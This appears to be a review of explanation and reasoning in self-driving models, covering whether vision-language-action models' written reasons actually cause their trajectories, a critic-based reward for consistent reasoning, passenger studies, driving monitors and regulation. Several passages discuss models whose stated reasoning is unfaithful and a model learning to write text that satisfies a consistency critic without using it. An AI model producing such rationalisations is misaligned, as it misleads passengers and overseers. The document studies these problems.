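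The lack of correlation is across models, so it can't show whether the text influences the trajectory within any one model. A model could describe the road badly and base its driving on that description. Some low scores may also reflect the test's format. ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which the researchers attribute to a failure to read its answers.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests causation directly. In one scene, where the car is accelerating straight through a green light, Chembu and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with five rationales that contradict one another: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, turn right. They repeated this with the images, the car's motion history, or both hidden from the model.

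| Available besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 | Two general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect | Degenerate output |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect | Degenerate output |

When the models had the images, the rationales barely changed any of the four trajectories. Without the images, OpenREAD began to respond to the rationales, even though it still had its motion history, but Alpamayo 1.5 never did.

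### Why do the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ?

Two teams using different data both found that ORION's trajectory doesn't depend on the meaning of its written reasoning. This is consistent with its design, in which the planner never receives the written text.

Three teams tested how much Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning affects its driving, and they found a large effect, a moderate effect and no effect. Differences in the test scenes explain some of this disagreement. The large effect came from empty roads in CARLA, a simulator whose graphics look little like the real footage Alpamayo was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to make the model rely less on its cameras and more on the text, so they treat their figures as upper limits. They also placed obstacles on the simulated road while telling the model that the road was clear, and found that the text's influence depended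 on how visually prominent the obstacle was. The moderate effect came from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, which uses Alpamayo's own input format.

Strong images can't explain why replacing the text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5 in the benchmark, because the trajectory still didn't change when the model had neither images nor motion history. Perhaps the replacement text never reached the trajectory decoder in that set-up. The text did get through in OpenREAD, since the trajectories spread out when the images were hidden. Chembu and colleagues report no text that changed Alpamayo's trajectory, so their results can't distinguish a fault in the procedure from a model that ignores the text. Putting a model's own text back in, as the other two teams did, wouldn't settle this, because the trajectory would also stay the same if the text never arrived. Those teams can rule out the problem only because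 some of their edits had an effect. For this model, their results deserve more weight than a test on one scene.

Both teams that tested Alpamayo-R1 found it less responsive to the meaning of its text than Alpamayo 1.5. In CARLA, the effects on Alpamayo-R1 were three to five times weaker. In the recorded scenes, negating its decision moved the trajectory by 0.10 m, compared with 0.60 m for Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in that Alpamayo 1.5 had a further stage of reinforcement learning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, that stage rewarded agreement between text and action, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. The reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the connection between text and action, but nobody has isolated its effect.

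Yu and colleagues describe a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far when the written reasoning also changed as when it didn't. The new reasoning may have moved the trajectory, but a large disturbance, such as one that hides a pedestrian, could also change both without either affecting the other.

### Training a model to write faithful reasons

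Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to improve the reasoning itself. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. Training can improve one without the other. They compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, and the trajectory often got better even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

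Their remedy is a critic, a smaller model called Pinocchio that looks for breaks in a chain of reasoning. Their driving model first describes the scene, then justifies a move, then names the manoeuvre, and finally outputs a trajectory. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five links is consistent:

- images and scene description
- scene description and justification
- justification and named manoeuvre
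- named manoeuvre and trajectory
- justification and trajectory

During reinforcement learning, the driving model receives a reward that combines accuracy with these estimates, and a further term for keeping to the required format:

reward = −(trajectory error) + sum over the five links of log(probability of consistency) + format term

Because of the logarithm, a single broken link lowers the sum sharply. If the critic assigns all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If it assigns 0.9 to the first four and 0.1 to the last, because the model's reasoning supports stopping but its plan is to drive on, the sum falls to about −2.7.

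Foutter and colleagues trained their model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. The table compares it with the starting model and with models trained using two other rewards. One reward was for accuracy alone, and the other came from an AI judge that compared the model's reasoning with an expert's.

| Training | Trajectory error | All five links consistent | Images and description | Justification and trajectory |
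|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| AI judge | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points and increased the trajectory error by about 4%. The AI judge came close to Pinocchio overall and was better at keeping descriptions true to the images. The scores are somewhat circular, because Gemini, Google's AI model, supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also graded the final outputs. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini had agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the link.

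The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model gave a suitable reason and a matching trajectory in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, although the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The results for the trajectory alone are more persuasive, since the Pinocchio-trained model planned a suitable response in 31.8% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 15.4%.

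None of this shows that the written reasoning causes the car's actions. Foutter and colleagues prove that if the reasoning does determine the action, every link must be consistent, but they point out that consistent links don't prove that it does. A model could learn to write a sentence that matches its trajectory without using that sentence to compute the trajectory, and Pinocchio would reward it for the match.

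Rewarding consistency may also weaken causal reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on the causal questions in CausalDriveBench than the general-purpose model it came from. Chembu and colleagues suspect its consistency reward, which could discourage correct reasoning about situations that don't resemble ordinary driving. OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately from trajectories, and it lost only 2.3 points. This explanation is a guess based on three models that differ in many other ways.

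### The case for written reasoning

Written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't determine what the car does. Developers report that models drive better with it, and they can measure this without knowing whether the reasoning is faithful. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, the largest reported gain comes from AutoDrive-R², which writes a chain of reasoning, then criticises and revises it. Its average error in planned position was 0.19 m, against 1.45 m for the base model. Such comparisons reflect everything the developers changed in training, so the written reasoning may account for only part of the gain.

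Manalu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues that casts doubt on such gains. Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and input text. Planning could stay strong without the reasoning or even the images, but it got worse without the input text. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product. However, their experiment compares separately trained models, so it can't show whether the reasoning affects the trajectory in a model that does write it.

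Written reasoning may be more useful for training a driving model than for running it. Learning to write reasons can improve a model's internal features, as learning to mark them seems to have done for Xu and colleagues' network, and the model can use those features to plan a trajectory without using the text. Tang and colleagues describe methods that learn from full explanations and later run with shorter text or none, partly because generating text may take too long in a moving car. AdaThinkDrive writes out its reasoning only for scenes it classifies as needing it. OneVL replaces the written reasoning with a few internal values. On a planning test it scored 88.84 in 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasoning out. Training on written reasons might make such a model drive better, but the car would have no written reasons to show its passengers.

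## What do explanations, right or wrong, do to people's trust and understanding?

A passenger who wants to know why her car braked has only her view of the road and whatever the car shows or tells her. She can't mask parts of the camera image or rewrite the model's reasoning to find out. Researchers have tested how passengers and drivers respond to such messages, usually in simulators or with videos.

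### What the reviews of user studies recommend

*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles* is a systematic review by Zhu and colleagues (2025) at Queensland University of Technology. They searched five databases for work published between 2000 and April 2024, and kept 59 of the 266 articles they identified. According to a machine-written summary, the review's main advice to designers is to explain the car's reasoning as well as its actions, and to do so before the car acts, although the best moment is still uncertain. The summary also says designers should combine channels such as speech and a display only when the two are distinct, and otherwise use a display alone.

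*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) used a looser method. It covers 135 of the 169 papers from 2018 to 2023 found through a Google Scholar search, without formally assessing their quality. One study it describes found that people want explanations more in emergencies and near-crashes than in ordinary driving. In another, by Omeiza and colleagues, answers to "why not" questions improved people's understanding the most, although few driving papers offer such answers.

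The advice on timing comes from experiments summarised in *PsyLingXAV* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025). Explanations given before the car acted built more trust and caused less anxiety and mental effort than explanations given afterwards. An exception was when the car asked for permission first, which older drivers liked but younger and middle-aged drivers trusted less.

People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. In an experiment by Koo and colleagues, drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but they drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing. To learn from an AI driving coach, people may also need to know why the car acts as it does. *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving* describes interviews with people who had watched such a coach. Those who heard only what the car was doing wanted to know why, and one said they couldn't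 generalise without reasons.

The evidence that explanations reassure people is fairly consistent but not strong. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), a review written for designers of autonomous ships, found that anxiety fell in most of the car studies that measured it, though the drop was not always statistically significant. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) asked people where they would sit in a self-driving car with and without explanations. Of those who changed seats, 83.3% did so because they felt more relaxed with explanations. This figure excludes people who kept the same seat, and the question was hypothetical.

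### Trust that matches the car

More trust is an improvement only if the car deserves it. Kuznietsov and colleagues hope that explanations will help people calibrate their trust, which means matching it to what the vehicle can actually do. A simple measure would be:

calibration error = success rate a person expects − the car's actual success rate

Suppose a car gives way correctly to 99% of pedestrians in dry weather but only 90% in rain, and a passenger expects 99% in both. Her trust is right in dry weather and nine percentage points too high in rain. A useful explanation would lower her trust when it rains. An explanation that made her more confident in all weather would make the error worse, but it would count as a success in a study that measured only trust.

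To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to vary how well the car performs. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers adjusted their trust quickly once the car had clearly shown its limits. They also cite a study in which trained drivers reacted faster in emergencies and had better calibrated trust. People in these studies learned from the car's behaviour or from instruction, so the results don't show that explanations have the same effect. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports that earlier findings on how reliability and transparency interact are mixed.

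### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They showed 232 people in the United States, with an average age of about 24, short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions. The driving was identical in all three, and only the explanation changed:

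- The accurate version might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- The version with a wrong reason was "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- The version with a wrong action and a wrong reason was "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
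|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. The result in the last row surprised the researchers, because participants lost confidence in the car's driving even though it hadn't changed. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when acting on the false description would have made the car crash. Comfort fell by 0.38 points, which was not quite significant, although Kaufman and colleagues write in their discussion that people were "far less comfortable".

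A wrong reason reduced comfort more in scenes that participants considered harder to drive, and less in scenes they considered more dangerous. Perceived danger and difficulty were strongly correlated (0.69), so the two effects are hard to separate.

Participants may have been right to lose confidence. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might have faulty perception, which could matter at the next crossing. But this inference holds only if the explanation comes from the system that drives. The question-answering network by Atakishiyev and colleagues had no access to the driving agent, so its mistakes would not be evidence of how the agent drives. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators to reassure passengers that the car can drive even when its explanation is wrong. They add that the indicators could mislead people if the driving and explanation systems are connected.

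Such errors would probably matter less in daily use than the experiment suggests. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, and participants watched the same scene with both right and wrong explanations, which made the mistakes easy to notice. Afterwards, their general trust in self-driving cars had hardly changed, but they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

### Vague and specific explanations

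An explanation can also hide a mistake by leaving out detail. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) played spoken explanations to 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. On one ride the explanations were vague, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" for a traffic light. On another, the 22 explanations were specific, and one wrongly called a car a van.

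The same team's *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) adds a third ride, on which 12 of 24 specific explanations were wrong. The two papers appear to describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two independent results. They report the same numbers for the two rides they share, including average ranks too high for a comparison of only two rides.

The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Participants answered on seven-point scales and could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

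| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

None of the errors affected the driving, but increasing them from 5% to 50% lowered passengers' sense of safety by 1.07 points and raised their anxiety by 1.14, each about 0.8 of a standard deviation. One passenger wrote that the car had misunderstood its surroundings, "which made me trust its judgement less".

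Vague explanations and mostly correct specific ones had almost the same effect on passengers' anxiety and feelings of safety. The abstract of the 2024 paper links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, but the difference was only 0.04 points and not significant. In the 2023 paper, the urge to take over was about half a point weaker on the vague ride (p = 0.037). Omeiza and colleagues suggest that detail lets passengers judge the car's decisions and notice where they would have driven differently.

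They also conclude that both kinds of explanation made people feel safer and less anxious. The experiment can't show this, because every ride included explanations. They deliberately left out a ride without them, since earlier work had already found benefits from explanations.

If vague wording keeps passengers calm whether or not perception is failing, it works against trust calibration. The experiment doesn't quite test this because the researchers never set an error rate for the ride with vague wording. They list it as 0% in one table but call it undefined in the text.

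### A believable reason in a failing car

In both experiments, passengers could check the explanation against the road. That check doesn't help them detect an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as when the car brakes for an amber light but the reason shown on its screen is a pedestrian. That explanation would count as accurate by the standard Kaufman and colleagues used.

Suppose she rides in this car as it stops at ten traffic lights. Each time, someone is crossing, and the explanation on the screen mentions the pedestrian. She reasonably concludes that the car stops for people, so she doesn't reach for the brake at the eleventh crossing, which has no traffic light. Without those explanations, she might have wondered whether the car was responding to the lights or to the people.

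Research outside driving supports some of these findings. Omeiza and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. They also report that explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others.

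Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people are slow to trust a car that performs poorly, even when it explains its actions. The greater danger is therefore that explanations lead passengers to trust a car with a fault they haven't yet seen, such as one that appears only at crossings without lights.

None of the driving experiments described here tested whether a plausible but unfaithful explanation raises trust in a faulty car. Kaufman et al. and Omeiza et al. put errors in the explanations but kept the driving correct. Kaufman et al. removed three scenes from their analysis because the simulated car had made mistakes, such as speeding or crossing the centre line.

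Most of the ratings in the two experiments measure feelings about the car, and neither experiment asked participants to predict its behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by training a driving model to respond to lights and ignore pedestrians. They would drive two groups through the same junctions, telling one group in writing that the car stopped for the light and the other that it stopped for the pedestrian. At a crossing without a light, they would ask both groups what the car was about to do and record who braked.

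### Two kinds of research that rarely meet

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues divide the field into user-centred work, which researchers usually assess with people in simulators, and technical work, which they assess with numerical scores. Only 67 of the 135 papers in their review specify who the explanation is for. Of these, 32 address drivers, eight address passengers, seven address both, 16 address pedestrians and four address other vehicles. The other 68 seem aimed at technical users who want to understand how a model behaves.

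User studies seldom use what the technical work produces. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the review by Zhu and colleagues, that developers mostly decide what explanations contain, with little involvement from users. Kaufman and colleagues wrote every sentence in their experiment themselves, modeling them on those in the dataset by Kim and colleagues.

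Omeiza and colleagues started with a working explainer, a tree-based model that predicts the car's action. But whenever the prediction was wrong, a set of rules replaced the explanation with one based on the simulator's record of the scene. The team then edited the wording and timing by hand and added the errors, so passengers never heard the mistakes the explainer would have made on its own.

Some research both generates explanations and tests them on people, such as the tests in which people rated CEMA's explanations, but papers on auxiliary explanations rarely include a user study. The experiments therefore can't show whether heat maps, attention weights or a driving model's written reasoning improve passengers' trust or understanding. A finding that people like a correct, well-timed sentence from a researcher doesn't carry over to a generator whose reasons human judges accepted less than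 two-thirds of the time. Technical scores aren't enough either, because a heat map may do well on a deletion test and still mean nothing to a passenger.

It is also unclear how people would respond after months of riding in real traffic. The two experiments used videos of up to 30 seconds and rides of a few minutes, and participants were not at risk and could not take control.

Newer work tries to base explanations on how people talk about driving. Rakotonirainy and colleagues are analysing the spoken commentary of 37 experienced drivers, including instructors, to build explanation templates for different situations, which they plan to test on passengers. They also propose that a car should track the driver's gaze and explain why it is braking when the driver hasn't noticed a pedestrian. The templates should make explanations easier to follow, but they are based on how people explain driving,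 which may differ from how a network drives.

Rewording can add a cause that the original message didn't contain. Zadeh and colleagues give an example of a car's raw output: "There is no obstacle detected ahead. The car is initiating acceleration." Their framework would turn this into "I'm speeding up since ahead is clear." The new sentence is shorter and more natural, but it gives the clear road as the reason for accelerating, which the original did not. If the car had sped up because the vehicle behind was getting too close, only the reworded version would be false.

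## Can these explanations serve as evidence that a vehicle is safe?

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on what it is used for. An engineer looking for faults can use a heat map that is sometimes wrong, because she can test whatever it suggests. A regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road has to judge how it will behave in untested situations, which a heat map of a single braking decision can't show. Monitoring a moving car and investigating a crash have their own requirements.

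### Finding faults during development

A heat map of the braking scene might be red over the white stripes of the crossing as well as over the pedestrian. The engineer suspects that the network brakes for stripes, so she edits them out of 50 recordings of people crossing. In 20 of them, the car no longer brakes. Those 20 changed decisions, rather than the map, are her evidence of a dangerous fault. If the car had braked in all 50, she would have spent an afternoon checking a wrong suspicion. A map used to find faults only has to be right often enough to be worth following up.

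Normal-looking maps don't show that a network is sound. Even if no map highlights the stripes, the network may still depend on them, because a method can miss a cue that matters. To conclude that the network is sound, an engineer would have to assume that the maps reveal every fault.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, come close to this mistake. They discuss a vehicle-following network by Cui and colleagues that chooses between slowing down, keeping its speed and speeding up. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle in front, both vehicles' forward speeds, and what appear to be their sideways speeds. The sideways speeds had low Shapley values, and Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that developers could remove them. But a vehicle in front rarely moves sideways in ordinary traffic,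 so its sideways speed would have a low average Shapley value even if it mattered a great deal when that vehicle swerved to avoid something.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that developers also need different explanations for reproducing a failure and for preventing it. In their example, a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track with several obstacles. They remove obstacles and rerun the simulation, which requires no access to the controller's internals. With only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on the track, the car still crashes in the same way, and no smaller group of those three is enough to cause that crash. These three obstacles form a sufficient explanation. A developer can keep them and vary everything else to produce more crashes of the same kind.

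Removing obstacle 3 from the full track doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so that pair is a necessary explanation.

These explanations are reliable in a way that a heat map isn't, because each one comes from running the system. But under the definition, a failure is avoided if the car no longer fails in the same way, and crashes into different obstacles count as different failures. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 2 would therefore satisfy the definition, so a developer also has to check the new outcome.

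### Monitoring the car as it drives

A monitor has to flag the network's errors without raising false alarms. It doesn't have to explain the network, so its detection and false-alarm rates matter more than its faithfulness. Engineers can check a monitor more easily if it is readable.

Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one by Schmidt and colleagues, who first trained an agent by reinforcement learning to drive within safety constraints. They then trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and used the tree to check motion plans. A very small tree for the same job might be:

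- Is a person in the lane within stopping distance? If yes, accept only braking.
- If no, would the plan move the car in front of a vehicle less than two seconds behind? If yes, reject it.
- If no, accept the plan.

An engineer can check every branch of the tree and prove that this monitor never accepts a plan to accelerate towards a person within stopping distance. No heat map can support such a proof. But the proof holds only if the person is in the list of objects the tree receives. Schmidt and colleagues tested their tree only on simulated lane changes.

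Kuznietsov and colleagues tabulate 13 papers on readable monitors but give no detection or false-alarm rates for any of them. The lane-aware monitor by Yu and colleagues flagged seven of nine unsafe trajectories and 18 of 91 safe ones. If one plan in a thousand were unsafe, a monitor with those rates would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one. A car that braked at each alarm would hardly move. The rates in ordinary traffic could be very different, though. The heat-map statistics by Yang and colleagues predict risk to some extent but take minutes to compute.

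A passenger could also act as the monitor. Atakishiyev and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the "3" of a 35 mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that if the dashboard had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", someone in the car might have pressed an emergency button.

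This works only if the explanation is faithful, because the passenger needs to see the system's mistake. A generator trained on sensible human reasons might write "because the road is clear" and give no warning. The passenger also needs time. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² goes from 35 to about 53 mph in four seconds. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which people with four seconds' warning took over faster, but less well, than people with seven seconds. Comparing the sign with a speed limit stored in the car's map would be quicker than waiting for a passenger.

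Atakishiyev and colleagues also tested Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about videos, as an explainer. They gave it six recorded driving scenes, each 4 to 12 seconds long. It answered straightforward questions about three scenes correctly and failed on the other three. When asked why a car was turning left, although the car was actually turning right, it replied that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In a scene with no traffic light, a misleading question led it to report a red one. When a car drove through a red light, the model's explanation was that the light had turned green.

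The last answer is the most dangerous because it gives a reassuring reason for a serious error. Atakishiyev and colleagues chose the scenes and the trick questions themselves, so three failures in six is not an error rate. They suggest that a wrong answer could at least warn passengers of a malfunction and lead them to stop the trip. But Video-LLaVA has no connection to the driving system, so passengers might stop a car that was driving well.

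### SafeX

SafeX, the framework that Kuznietsov and colleagues propose, combines explanations with monitoring. Its "explainable monitoring system" uses information from the perception, planning and control modules to answer the user's questions and check each module's output. In one variant, the modules themselves are readable. In the other, all three are neural networks, and engineers attach explainers and monitors to them.

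In the black-box variant of the braking scene, the detector might report a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van, and a heat map would mark the pixels that influenced the detector. The random forest by Ponn and colleagues would estimate how well the detector is likely to be working, and the concept model by Keser and colleagues would check the detection.

The neural planner then plans to stop. A second heat map shows where the car might be heading, and a decision tree like the one by Schmidt and colleagues checks the plan. CEMA ranks the causes of the stop. A neural controller applies the brakes, and clustering groups this response with similar earlier ones, perhaps firm stops on dry roads. If the passenger asks why the car braked, the monitoring system can turn CEMA's ranking into a sentence.

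Several of these parts don't yet fit together. The tree would have to be trained on braking as well as lane changes. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest running CEMA with the readable tree-search planner it was built on, but the planner in this variant is a neural network, so the passenger would hear why a different planner would have stopped. This variant also has no monitor for the controller, because clustering describes a response but doesn't assess whether it is safe.

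A readable function could take over as a fallback, but Kuznietsov and colleagues also don't say how the car should decide which is wrong when the network and the monitor disagree. If the concept model rejects a real pedestrian, following the monitor could be fatal. SafeX is a proposal, and the review reports no tests of it. The review acknowledges that monitors take computing power from the main system.

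### Do imperfect checks catch one another's errors?

Kuznietsov and colleagues defend SafeX with the "Swiss cheese" model of safety. Every layer of protection has holes, but an error gets through only where the holes line up, so several imperfect methods could be safer together than any of them alone.

How much safer depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous errors:

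errors missed by both = errors missed by monitor A × share of those that monitor B also misses

If monitors A and B each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If B misses 60% of the errors that A misses, 6% get past both. If they always miss the same errors, adding B achieves nothing. A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor raises an alarm on 5% of safe plans and these alarms are unrelated, the car would have to deal with an alarm on almost 10% of safe plans.

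Many of the layers in SafeX are likely to fail together. If the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark van, the concept model may miss her too, because it uses the same camera image. If the concept model checks only the objects that the detector reports, it never considers her. The planner and the decision tree then receive a list of objects that omits her, and the decision tree approves the plan to drive on. CEMA could correctly explain that the planner kept going because no listed object blocked the lane. The car then hits her even though every layer after perception worked properly.

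The altered speed sign could cause a similar failure. A monitor by Kronenberger and colleagues checks traffic-sign recognition by looking at colours, shapes, and numbers or symbols. A sticker that makes a 3 look like an 8 to the main network might also fool the monitor. A stored map would be more likely to catch this error because it fails for different reasons, such as a recent change to the limit. A laser scanner could help with the hidden pedestrian, since it doesn't depend on the colour of her clothes.

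One monitor in the review, by Gilpin and colleagues, comes closer to comparing independent sources. It collects explanations from lower-level systems, such as perception and control, and combines them using logical rules and common-sense knowledge. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if the controller is braking hard while perception reports an empty road. A contradiction can reveal an error that neither system would find alone, but the monitor would miss a mistake that left the explanations consistent with each other.

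The Swiss cheese argument holds that several imperfect safety layers can together catch failures that a single layer would miss. Heat maps and Shapley values barely count as layers in a moving car, because nobody is watching them and they trigger no alarm unless another program checks them. The argument therefore supports using different sensors and monitors more than it supports adding explanations. Engineers could test it by running all the monitors on the same set of known failures and counting the failures that every monitor missed, but Kuznietsov and colleagues report no such count.

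### Assigning responsibility after a crash

Investigators need to know what actually caused a particular decision, because blame and compensation can depend on it. A plausible but incorrect explanation could protect the wrong party, and the company that built the explainer may be one of the parties. However, investigators have weeks to test an explanation.

Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the Molly problem, in which a car with no occupants hits a girl named Molly and nobody sees it happen. They argue that only an accurate log of the car's actions and explanations could reveal what happened. They divide the inquiry into three phases. Before the collision, did the car obey the speed limit, detect Molly and brake? When it hit her, did it register the collision and stop? Afterwards, did it alert the emergency services? In a survey they cite, 97% of 296 respondents expected the software to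 be aware of the collision, and 94% expected it to stop the car.

Most of these questions can be answered without any explanation, because an ordinary data recorder logs speed, braking, stopping and emergency calls. Detection is harder to establish, because an end-to-end network may not have a list of detected objects like the one a modular stack logs. A logged sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian" wouldn't prove that the network detected one, because the sentence may be a rationalisation.

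Better evidence would come from keeping the sensor data and the exact software version, then rerunning the network on the original scene and on edited versions of it. The United Nations' new rules on automated driving may require some of these recordings. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a proposed amendment under which the car would keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 12 m/s, the car covers 84 m in the seven seconds before the event, so the images would probably include Molly stepping out but not a speed sign that the car misread half a kilometre earlier. Images alone may also not be enough to reproduce the decision if the network used radar or stored information from earlier frames.

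The distinction that Yaacov and colleagues draw also matters in court. If a worn lane marking and a faulty detector were each enough to cause a crash, the road authority could truthfully say that the crash would have happened even with a clear marking, and the supplier could truthfully say that it would have happened even with a working detector.

### Approving a vehicle

Explanations must meet the highest standard when they are used to approve a vehicle, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of why the vehicle stopped once is evidence only about that stop. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider Shapley values, attention maps and heat maps useful, but not sufficient for regulations and courts.

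The main international standards are mostly about processes and risk. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It grades these hazards from A, the lowest, to D, and sets out a "V-model" in which engineers break safety requirements into smaller parts, build the parts, and then test back up to the complete vehicle. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that the standard wasn't written with learned models in mind. Atakishiyev and colleagues list four problems that Salay and colleagues found with such models: training twice on the same data can produce different behaviour, the data may leave out dangerous situations, measured error rates may not hold on the road, and people can't interpret the model. Explanations mainly address the last problem.

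ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, it requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, but doesn't define these for AI. Suppose a manufacturer chose a limit of one missed pedestrian per 10 million kilometres. A standard rule of statistics gives the distance needed to support that claim with 95% confidence, if the test cars miss nobody:

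distance = 3 ÷ permitted rate = 30 million km

Sensible heat maps don't reduce the testing needed to show that a vehicle is safe. A proof that the planner always brakes for a detected pedestrian could reduce the testing needed for the planner, but not for the detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still in development when Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote their review. ISO published it in December 2024, and it calls for a structured argument that the AI component is safe enough. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

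The new UN rules are closer to law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them in June. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance after sale, and fit the car with a data storage system. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

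The drafts' central document is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. None of these accounts mentions a duty to explain individual decisions.

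The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation. Countries have six months from 30 July to object to the UN Regulation, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the framework to enter into force in about a month. Officials were still drafting advice on what counts as evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

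The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Its requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to cars directly, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions concerns other uses, such as hiring and credit. The approval rules for fully automated vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

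| Rule or standard | Explanation of individual decisions? | On-board data recording? | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | No | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | No | No | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | Yes, for the AI component |
| UN rules on automated driving | None in the published summaries | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Not for vehicles | Not directly | Not directly |

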